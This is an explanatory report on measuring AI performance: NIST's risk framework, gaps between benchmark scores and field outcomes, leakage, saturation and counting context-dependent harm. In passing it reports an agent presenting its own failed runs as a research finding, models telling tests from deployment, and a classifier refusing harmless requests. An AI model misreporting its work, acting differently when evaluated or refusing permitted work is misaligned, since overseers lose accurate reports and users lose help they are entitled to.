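# Field Data, Affected Communities and Benchmarks in the Measurement of AI Performance

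## What is compared when field data are set against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on an AI system outside its place of use. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and buyers often treat a good score as the first evidence that the system is fit for a job. Field data come from a system's actual use and include logs, outcomes, complaints and interviews. Benchmarks and field data measure different things, so they can support different conclusions about a system without either being wrong.

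An imaginary clinic buys a tool for medical advice that has passed a medical licensing exam with a high mark. Each exam question gave the tool a complete case in correct English, with the patient's age, history and test results, and a short list of answers. In the clinic, patients type to it from home and leave out whatever they think unimportant. Nurses paste in notes full of abbreviations, and interpreters relay questions and replies for patients who speak another language. The exam mark reflects only how the tool answered a set of questions, while whether patients get the right care also depends on the people around the tool and the clinic's routines.

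The clinic can find out how the tool performs with such users without waiting for complaints. In field testing, evaluators observe people using a system in realistic conditions, before or after release. For example, thirty patients and two interpreters could try the tool while a doctor stands by to correct its advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a similar pilot under the name ARIA. Field testing produces field data if it takes place after release. Tests before release produce something close to it, though people who know that a doctor is standing by may behave differently from people alone at home at night.

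The patient at the keyboard, the nurse and the interpreter are all users. The clinic is the operator because it put the tool into service, sets the rules for its use and can switch it off. Suppose the clinic also lets the tool read referral letters and rank patients for appointments. A patient ranked near the bottom waits four months as a result, though she has never opened the tool and may not know that it exists. NIST's *Appendix A* to its AI Risk Management Framework includes among affected individuals and communities everyone who is directly or indirectly affected by a system or a decision based on its output, and says they "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". An affected community is a group whose members bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it.

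Which field data can exist about people depends on whether they use a system or are only affected by it. Usage logs record what users type, and satisfaction surveys usually go to account holders. Neither covers a patient whom a tool ranks last. NIST's first draft of the framework, from March 2022, described transparency as information available to a user. Avanade, an IT consulting company, commented that the targets of facial recognition and pedestrians in the path of a driverless vehicle are not using the system. The final text (NIST, 2023) refers to individuals who interact with a system, whether or not they are aware of it. This wording is broader, but it still poorly describes a patient whose referral letter a tool has processed.

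A contextual risk is a risk whose probability or severity depends on the setting and the people involved. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a slide presentation, has risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In the simplest case the composite is a product, and for a contextual risk both factors vary with the setting *s* and the group *g*:

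*R*(*s*, *g*) = *p*(*s*, *g*) × *m*(*s*, *g*)

Suppose the tool recommends ibuprofen for back pain. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it can seriously harm someone with chronic kidney disease, so *m* is larger for that patient. The probability *p* is also larger if the patient speaks through an interpreter in a ten-minute appointment and nobody asks about kidney problems. An exam question on the same point would mention the kidney disease, and the tool would answer correctly. The clinic could not tell from the exam score how often that information is missing in practice.

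### What NIST asks for in Measure 4

The AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. Its core has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories and then into numbered subcategories, each of which is a result for the organisation to reach. Most of the Measure function concerns the AI system, but in Measure 4 the organisation gathers feedback on whether its tests and metrics work.

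Under Measure 4.1, an organisation ties its methods for identifying risks to the deployment setting, consults domain experts and other end users about those methods, and documents them. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, explains that testing staff may find it hard to judge impacts in the context of use, and that the people who use a system or live with its decisions often describe its risks best. It recommends that users be able to share their doubts openly and in connection with their own tasks, that human factors specialists develop the feedback sessions, and that the design control for bias in both interviewer and user. In the clinic, an interpreter might mention in such a session that the tool's sentences are too long to relay accurately. The clinic could then start checking what patients have understood, which an exam score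 would not have prompted it to do.

Measure 4.2 concerns the results of measurement. Domain experts and others involved with the system help validate whether it performs consistently as intended where people use it. If the clinic's audit finds 96 percent of replies acceptable but the nurses report rewriting one reply in three, the clinic needs to explain the difference before it relies on the audit figure. NIST suggests that organisations assess both positive and negative feedback, ask how confident users are in the output, and measure how often users override the system, as when a nurse sets aside the tool's advice. An override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a fall could mean either that the tool has improved or that the nurses have stopped checking.

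Under Measure 4.3, organisations should identify and document measurable "performance improvements or declines". NIST names two sources for these: consultations with people involved in the system or affected by it, including communities, and field data on the system's trustworthiness and the risks relevant to its setting.

The words "or declines" were added after the second draft. The corresponding line in the March 2022 draft covers only measurable performance improvements that come out of consultations. NIST's second draft, from August 2022, of which it hosts a copy with comments by Avanade, has nearly the same line, numbered 4.3, with a call for documentation added. Field data and affected communities do not appear in either version of the line. Both drafts also give "participatory methods" as an example of a performance improvement, which is odd, since these are ways of consulting people,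 not gains in performance. An organisation could have met the drafts by recording every fix that its consultations produced and leaving out whatever had got worse, but it cannot meet the final wording that way.

Other edits went the opposite way. Measure 1.3 in the second draft called for consultation with affected communities in support of assessments, without conditions. In the final text NIST added "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that imposes a risk on other people decides whether to consult them. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, had argued in its comment on the second draft that communities should have more than a "consultative" role and act as key decision-makers.

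The order of the subcategories creates a further weakness. Measure 4.3 names affected communities, but Measure 4.1, where the organisation settles what to measure, does not. An organisation can document a decline only in something it already tracks. If nobody asked low-ranked patients what mattered to them, the clinic may have no earlier figure for their waits. NIST partly addresses this in the Playbook by suggesting that organisations evaluate end users' feedback alongside feedback from affected communities. Measure 3.3 also calls for ways for both groups to report problems and appeal outcomes, but patients can appeal against the ranking only if they know about it.

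### Seven characteristics and their field indicators

"Performance" in Measure 4.3 covers more than accuracy. The framework has seven trustworthiness characteristics, each with its own subcategory (Measures 2.5 to 2.11). NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so the indicators here are only examples of what the clinic could track.

| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief | A field indicator for the clinic |
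|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions | Share of sampled replies that a reviewing doctor finds correct |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Emergency admissions within three days, per 1,000 patients whom the tool told to wait |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them | Hours from an outage or attack to normal service |
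| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes | Share of complaints that receive a reply from a named person, with the tool's part in the case explained |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means | Share of patients who can say in their own words why they got the advice |
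| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design protects autonomy, identity and dignity, including control over personal information | Confirmed disclosures of patient data per 10,000 conversations |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Difference in error rate between conversations with and without an interpreter |

These quantities have no common unit. In comments on the second draft, Avanade's reviewer asked how anyone should compare a measurement of whether a model is explained with a measurement of safety risk. The final framework provides no method for converting between them, and there is probably no general one. NIST holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and that trade-offs are usual. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, and an organisation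 may have to choose between a more accurate model and a more interpretable one. Analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the setting.

A single software update can improve one indicator and worsen another. Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 conversations a month, 900 directly in English and 100 through an interpreter, and reviewers find errors in 10 percent of each group. An update cuts the error rate to 5 percent in the direct conversations but raises it to 20 percent in the interpreted ones. Validity improves because total errors fall from 100 to 65, but fairness declines because the gap between the groups grows from zero to 15 percentage points. A clinic that looks only at the average would accurately document an improvement under Measure 4.3 but miss the decline in fairness. Reporting results separately for each group (disaggregation)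 would show both changes. The clinic might then give the tool access to full patient records so that it relies less on what the interpreter conveys. Errors would probably fall again, but any data leak would do more damage.

The clinic needs a baseline and some idea of normal variation before it can call a change a decline. The Playbook's suggested actions for Measure 4.3 include baseline quantitative measures, a description of normal operating values, qualitative evidence to complement the numbers, and an analysis of how much performance varies, and should vary, after an update. In the example, errors in interpreted conversations doubled from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100. The standard error of that difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05, so the rise of 0.10 is two standard errors, about the conventional limit of what would be attributed to chance. With 50 interpreted conversations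 a month, the same doubling is only 1.4 standard errors, and the clinic could not distinguish it from chance. A decline takes longest to show up in the numbers when the group is small, so an interpreter's remark that the replies have been harder to translate since Tuesday may well be the earlier warning.

NIST does not specify how large a decline an organisation must record, but it suggests in the Playbook that organisations define their own acceptable performance limits.

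### A voluntary framework under revision

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and open to organisations of every size and sector, which can apply it to varying degrees. An operator can therefore ignore Measure 4.3 unless a law or contract separately requires monitoring. Commenting on the first draft, Avanade suspected that companies weighing AI risks against all their other risks would probably protect their own assets and processes before users or the public. NIST published the framework without evidence that organisations following it end up with more trustworthy systems, and its *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) lists evaluating this among the agency's future activities.

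The text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* will probably change soon. On the framework's main page, NIST describes version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, as under revision, and no revised version had appeared by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected to removing the diversity references, arguing that bias in AI is a proven problem. Measure 4.1 to 4.3 mention none of these subjects, so a narrow edit would leave them unchanged. The fairness characteristic is more likely to change, since NIST currently explains it in terms of "equality and equity".

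On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the change left existing legal definitions alone for now. By the next day NIST had retitled its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, though the framework there still has its old name.

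## Why a benchmark score may not hold in use

Suppose the clinic's tool has passed its exam with a high mark, and the nurses still rewrite one reply in three. Four quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, help to locate the trouble. *B* is the benchmark score. *F* is the score of the same system, under the same scoring rule, on inputs from actual use. *H* is the score of people who work with the system on those inputs, so it depends on what the nurse or patient concludes as well as on what the tool wrote. *V* is the value of the outcomes that follow, for instance the share of patients who end up with the right care. Then

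*B* − *V* = (*B* − *F*) + (*F* − *H*) + (*H* − *V*)

*F* and *H* cancel on the right side, so the equation holds for any numbers and proves nothing by itself. It is useful because the three differences have different causes and each requires different data to measure.

### Cases, people and outcomes

Suppose the tool answers 92 percent of exam questions correctly, but only 80 percent of the messages patients send. After reading its replies, 65 percent of patients choose the right course of action, and 60 percent get the right care. The total gap is 32 percentage points: 12 between exam questions and patients' messages, 15 between the tool's answers and patients' choices, and 5 between those choices and the care patients get.

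The 12-point difference is the case gap, *B* − *F*. Real messages are messier than exam questions and come from a different mix of people than the exam was written for. The clinic can measure this gap without watching anyone use the tool, by collecting a sample of real messages and having doctors mark the tool's replies.

The interaction gap, *F* − *H*, accounts for 15 points. A patient may misread a correct reply, or distrust it and do something else. Measuring this gap requires human participants, because marking a reply does not show what the reader did with it.

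The last 5 points are the proxy gap, *H* − *V*. A proxy outcome is a quantity that evaluators measure in place of the one that matters. Here the proxy is the patient's choice, and a patient who rightly decides to see a doctor may have to wait three weeks for an appointment. To put *V* on the same scale as a test score, someone also has to decide how bad a missed infection is compared with a wasted visit, and there is no neutral way to do that. *V* alone also doesn't show whether the tool is worth having, because 60 percent is a loss if 70 percent of patients got the right care before the clinic bought it.

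Any of these gaps can be negative. If nurses catch most of the tool's errors, *H* is higher than *F*. *V* can exceed *H* because most sore throats clear up whatever anyone advises. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel out, so that the benchmark score matches the outcomes. A clinic in that position depends on its nurses more than it realises, and its outcomes would get worse if it cut their hours.

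All three gaps change with time. The case gap widens if a new housing estate brings in patients who speak another language. The interaction gap may shrink as nurses learn which replies to distrust, then grow again once they get used to the tool and stop checking. The proxy gap tends to widen when a developer tunes a system to the score, because a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

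The system can also change while keeping the same name. When Anthropic re-released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added a safety classifier that passes flagged requests to an older model. The classifier also flagged some harmless coding requests. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the re-released model solved 54.8 percent of the tasks on Mercor's coding benchmark, roughly 10 points fewer than when it debuted in June. The safeguards affect scores even more in some other subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, or 56 percent if refusals count as failures. The higher figure would have misled a chemistry teacher who bought the model because of it.

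### The same system with a different mix of people

A case gap can arise even when the test questions are sound and the system has not changed. Suppose a system is right for 95 percent of people in group A and 70 percent of people in group B. On a test that is nine-tenths group A, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent. In a town where the groups are the same size, it scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 percent.

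If *w* is group A's share of the test and *u* its share of the people in the field, the gap is

*B* − *F* = (*w* − *u*) × (accuracy for A − accuracy for B) = (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.10

The gap disappears if the test has the same mix of groups as the town. It also disappears if the system is equally accurate for both groups, whatever the mix, so a developer who closes the difference in accuracy also makes the headline score apply better to towns with a different mix. If the mixes were swapped, so that the test had equal groups and the town was nine-tenths group A, the test would understate performance by 10 points.

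Someone who knows the accuracy for each group can reweight the results to fit the town, but the accuracy for the small group is usually hard to estimate. A test of 200 questions with this mix has only 20 from group B, so the standard error of the 70 percent is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 points, and the true figure could plausibly be 50 or 90 percent. Reweighting also assumes that the group B people in the test are like those in the town, which is doubtful if the test participants were recruited at a university. Even the corrected average of 82.5 percent doesn't match the accuracy for either group, since people in group B get a wrong answer six times as often as people in group A.

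The same arithmetic can produce a false alarm. If the town's population shifts over some years from nine-tenths group A to an even split, the system's average falls by 10 points and the tool appears to be getting worse. Separate figures for each group would show that its performance for both had not changed.

### Validity, leaked questions and saturation

Measurement researchers distinguish external validity from construct validity, and a benchmark can fall short on either. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. It is low when a result holds for one group of people but not another. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam might test textbook recall equally well in Lagos and Leeds but still be a poor test of diagnosis, because a doctor making a diagnosis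 has to work out what to ask and doesn't have five possible answers to choose from.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding, raises both questions. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. External validity is in question because a score on these tasks may not carry over to, for example, a bank's old accounting software. Construct validity depends on whether fixing a well-described issue amounts to "software engineering", the label under which developers reported the score.

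OpenAI, which had built the Verified version, stopped using it in February 2026, partly because of leakage. If test questions and their solutions are in a model's training data, the model can reproduce an answer it has seen, which raises *B* without raising *F*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in this way and recommends a different one.

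The other reason is faulty tests, which push scores down rather than up. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is 82 tasks, or roughly 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 percent. The best model score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and it is hard to say how much of that rise came from better coding and how much from memorized answers.

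A benchmark also wears out as systems improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of saturation, the state in which nearly all systems solve nearly all the questions. The power of a question to tell leading systems apart is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best systems, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks at zero. A question far below the frontier separates nobody because every system gets it right, and one far above it separates nobody because every system fails. As *c* rises, the information left in a fixed test moves into its hardest questions. If every leading system solves 480 of 500 questions, the remaining 20 decide the ranking and no two systems can differ by more than 4 points,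 however differently they behave in a clinic.

Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of this formula rather than estimating it from scores. They also expect hard questions to leak less because specialists write them under controlled conditions. That is plausible for new exam questions, but SWE-bench's tasks came from public code, so their difficulty did not protect them from leaking. Keeping questions secret slows leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults like those OpenAI found.

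Even a secret test may not show how a model ordinarily behaves, because models can tell test settings from real deployment more often than they used to (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

### Assumptions that a benchmark cannot check

A better benchmark could avoid leakage and saturation, but Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that this would not be enough in medicine. They say language models do worse in care than on tests mainly because of what the test designers assumed about users, and that better questions cannot show whether some of those assumptions hold.

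They write the difference between performance in deployment and on the benchmark as a sum, Σ Γ*ₐ*, where Γ*ₐ* is the contribution of assumption *a*. The assumptions fall into two classes according to the data needed to check them. Conversations alone are enough to check task assumptions, such as that patients phrase their questions as doctors would. Outcome assumptions require data on what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether patients follow the advice or whether health workers' good opinion of a tool is associated with better care. They cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with AI help but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

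As an example, Raman and colleagues broke down the results of an Oxford experiment on medical advice for the public. Language models identified the relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given a complete description written by a doctor. The figure was 83 percent with single messages in patients' own words and 64 percent in back-and-forth conversation. The people using the models identified the condition in only 34 percent of cases. Of the 61-point gap, task assumptions therefore account for 31 points (12 + 19) and outcome assumptions for 30. On these numbers, a better benchmark could have closed about half of the gap.

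How this split divides between the case gap and the interaction gap depends on what counts as an input. If the whole conversation counts, the case gap is 31 points and the interaction gap is 30. If only the opening message counts, they are 12 and 49. The second reading seems better, because a patient's later messages depend on the tool's replies, so a different tool would have led to a different conversation. Neither version includes the proxy gap, because the 34 percent measures correct identification, not health. The individual contributions also depend on the order of the analysis. If it had started with conversation and then turned to patients' wording, the 12 and the 19 could have been different, though their sum would have been the same. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method as a way to rank assumptions by importance. They also warn that figures from one experiment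 may not generalise.

They propose a form called a BenchmarkCard, on which a benchmark's designers state who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed, whether there is one message or several, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome they scored. A buyer then notes beside each answer whether it holds locally. For the clinic's exam, the buyer would write "no" on nearly every line. The clinic would then check the task assumptions, which is comparatively cheap, and reserve behavioural studies or randomised trials for the outcome assumptions that could matter most.

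Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by saying that a few samples from the place of use are enough to test a task assumption. This is only partly true. A small sample can reveal a large difference between test questions and real ones, but if it shows none, the sample may have been too small. Nobody has yet shown that the cards change what buyers do.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, find three recurring failures across 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law. In the first, which they call proxy displacement, evaluators treat a convenient number as if it were the thing they care about. For example, coding assistants with high scores for passing tests have produced security flaws in nearly 40 percent of their solutions, and a health programme that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for medical need enrolled too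 few Black patients. In this report's terms, this is a large proxy gap, and often nobody has tried to measure it.

Temporal collapse means mistaking immediate performance for lasting ability. Students may finish more exercises with an AI assistant but remember less a month later. The value *V* then depends on when someone measures it, and a benchmark that takes an afternoon cannot measure the later result. In distributional concealment, a good average hides poor results for some groups or places, as in the invented town.

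The remedy that Mondal and Bhardwaj propose is to measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person is able to do:

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before)

*C* is a list of indicators, such as decision quality, retention and safety, for a given person, goal and setting. The "before" can be the person's ability prior to using the system, to measure lasting change, or their current unassisted ability, to measure how much the system helps them now. A student can score well on the second comparison and badly on the first.

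Mondal and Bhardwaj give the example of an imaginary coding assistant with a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. The average is about −0.13 with equal weights, but if seniors count for 80 percent and the others for 10 percent each, it is +0.24, and the company would buy the product. They accept a weighted average for reporting, since a buyer has to decide somehow, but keep it out of the definition because averaging can hide the losses.

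In many fields, systems with high benchmark scores have performed poorly in use. The documented failures cannot show how often this happens, because people rarely write papers about deployments that went as the benchmark suggested.

### The case for more realistic benchmarks

Mondal and Bhardwaj partly accept the objection that these benchmarks were artificial and that evaluators should build realistic ones, but they point out that a test using cost as a stand-in for medical need still does so when it is made harder. Raman and colleagues exempt coding from their argument because, they say, evaluators can reproduce a programmer's working conditions in a sandbox, so coding tests represent actual use.

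Coding also has a case gap. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its successor SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests that real developers had typed to coding agents. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7 percent of the benchmark tasks gave so little information. The other benchmark tasks also included information such as steps to reproduce a bug, details of the computer it occurred on, or a description of what the program should do instead.

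Kim and colleagues then built a test that varies the request but keeps the job the same. They used a language model to sort the sentences of each benchmark task by the kind of information they contained, and to rewrite them in the casual style of the real requests. Human annotators checked samples from each stage. Of the 1,229 tasks, 381 had every kind of information and passed the quality checks. The researchers turned each one into a family of variants with the same underlying code and correct solution. For the main comparison, they drew one variant per family, in proportions that matched the real requests, and ran each of seven models three times on both the original and the realistic wording.

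All seven models scored lower with realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 points. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 (34.1 to 30.1 percent) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9 to 45.9 percent). Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. A buyer choosing between those two models by their original scores would have paid more for one that was no better with realistic requests.

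Because the variants differ in one respect at a time, Kim and colleagues could also test, on four of the models, which missing information lowered scores. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. Removing the reproduction steps, the computer details and the miscellaneous remarks from a bug report lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the sentence about what the program should do instead lowered them by another 8.0. The case gap in this instance therefore has a fairly specific cause, which a coding tool could easily address by asking the user what the right behaviour would be.

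The 6.4-point drop estimates *B* − *F* for one-message requests, but it reflects only the change in wording. The programs are still the same open-source Python projects and similar software, and the seven models did not include the strongest of the time. The drop may also somewhat overstate failure, because when a request does not specify the desired behaviour, an agent can choose one that the user would have accepted but the original tests reject.

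The Remote Labor Index is more realistic because it consists of whole jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analyses. Most came from professionals on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent leakage.

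In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Many of the failures were elementary, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent, about 99 projects, in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 2.5 percent figure describes systems from a year ago, so it is no longer good evidence of what AI cannot do.

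Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. This setup is closer to how a firm would deploy the system, so the comparison with 2025 is fair for what people can get done with AI, but less informative about the models alone.

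### Which gaps a realistic test can close

RealSWE and the Remote Labor Index both narrow the case gap, but in different ways. Kim and colleagues made the requests realistic and left the jobs unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues used real jobs but kept only those with a complete brief, and went back to the freelancers when material was missing. The index therefore excludes jobs where the client sends only two vague lines and a blurred photograph. Both benchmarks also depend on real-world material. RealSWE relies on those 718 requests, which are field data, and it will need new ones as developers change how they write to coding agents.

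RealSWE does not test back-and-forth with users, since it allows one message and no reply. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, and they caution that a system with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. Evaluators can simulate users with another language model, which Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend for testing how a system might affect people over months. They add that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test, so evaluators need to check the simulated user's behaviour against data from real deployments before relying on it.

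Human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which is closer to what a client pays for than a count of passed tests. Some of the proxy gap remains because the evaluator is not the client and spends about eleven minutes on a project. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work whose success takes time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in search results.

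The index also includes a clear example of a proxy that became less accurate over time. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace human judges and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched theirs, at about 3 percent. On newer models, it passed far more work than people did: 17.9 percent against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 percent against 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude, which a judge could see only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it remained usable for comparing them. But within a few model generations, it was overstating the share of work a client would accept by a factor of two or three.

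### Scores that are too low

Most of the literature is about systems that perform worse in use than on benchmarks, but a benchmark can also understate how well a system performs in the field. OpenAI's faulty tests are one example. Another is a test set-up that doesn't give an agent the right software or enough time, so the agent fails at jobs it could do on a properly equipped computer.

Users can improve a system's performance as well as worsen it. A developer who gets a wrong fix after a vague request can reply that the function should return zero, and the second attempt may be right. RealSWE scores that exchange as a failure, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their design. The value of such help depends on whether the user can recognise a bad answer. A programmer can often do this by running the code, but a patient with chest pain often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

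An all-or-nothing score also hides useful partial work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers in an experiment so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65 percent is a failure for someone who wants to hand over the whole job, but the same output may save half a day for an employee with the time and skill to find such mistakes.

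A later evaluation, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard either, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. By October, however, Hong and colleagues had removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The average therefore excludes the task for which the system had proved most useful.

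## How to define and count harm that depends on context

In the imaginary clinic, 60 percent of patients got the right care. Of the other 40 percent, some lost an afternoon in a waiting room, some recovered anyway, and a few became seriously ill at home. A count of harm has to separate these cases because not all of these patients were harmed.

Suppose an interpreter tells the clinic's manager that the tool harms patients who need an interpreter. To count this harm, the manager first has to define it, for instance as a delay in treating a serious infection. She then specifies whose harm counts, in this case that of patients who speak through an interpreter, including children whose parents speak for them. She also needs an indicator, which could be an emergency admission within three days of advice to wait. The exposure is the number of people who could have been harmed, or of uses that could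 have led to harm, so she counts only interpreted conversations that ended in advice to wait. She might compare the tool with the nurses' phone line it replaced. Finally, she has to decide how to weigh severity, such as how much more a month in intensive care should count than a night under observation.

The result might be 9 admissions in 600 such conversations (1.5 percent), with two of the nine patients in intensive care, compared with 5 admissions in 600 on the old phone line. If the manager instead divides the same nine admissions by all 12,000 conversations of the year, the rate is 0.075 percent. Neither the nine nor the 600 includes a mother who gave up on the tool halfway and did not seek care elsewhere.

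### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on who receives the advice. They had three leading models answer health and finance questions that anyone might ask, and paid professionals in both fields to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model then rated each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients. For high-vulnerability clients, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For low-vulnerability clients, they stayed at 5 or 6.

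Real users might mention their circumstances, which would let the model adjust. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added up to five facts about the client to each question. They used either facts that professionals considered relevant to safety or facts that ordinary users said they would disclose, but neither fully closed the gap.

Those clients were invented, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the real chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations. Without background information about the users, a language model rated 21 to 26 percent of these as high-risk, depending on the country. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could also compile a profile of lasting health facts from the user's earlier chats. When the model was given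 this profile, the share of these conversations it rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6 to 10 percent of those first rated high-risk became low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, from 28–38 percent high-risk to 55–68 percent. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most healthy adults but can injure someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

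These are ratings of risk, and nobody knows how many of the users came to harm. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but that check could not reveal dangerous replies that the judge had missed. A judge given a list of illnesses may also be quicker to rate a reply as dangerous. Repeating the ratings with profiles shuffled between users could have shown how much of the rise came from this effect.

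The amount of harm the study finds also depends heavily on the unit of exposure. About one conversation in five was high-risk, but 52 to 62 percent of the people who asked about health had at least one such conversation. The second figure grows as people's histories get longer, even if the system never changes. Each conversation also received the score of its worst message, so long conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations among the possible causes of one of their most worrying results, a steady rise in the high-risk share from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. A rate per message would help to separate the effect of length from worse advice.

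The person at risk may not be the user. In Nigeria, 11 percent of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1 percent of men's. In one case in the data, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been near an infected person.

Whether a term indicates harm also depends on the surrounding text. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes safety filters that search for terms such as "self-harm", which can appear in a message from someone in crisis, a public health campaign or an advertisement for therapy. A filter that counts matches treats all three alike, so its count is a poor measure of danger.

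### Effects beyond the output

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sort the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a false or abusive reply. Second-order effects are longer-term consequences of its use, such as changes in how people behave or work. Third-order effects are broader changes that follow from AI's role in society. In the clinic, advice to wait is a first-order effect. If nurses gradually stop checking such advice, that is a second-order effect. If every clinic in a region stopped staffing a phone line, that would be a third-order effect. Schwartz and colleagues argue that benchmarks capture only first-order effects and that studying the others requires observing people as they use AI in context. *Reality Check* is a position paper and presents no data of its own.

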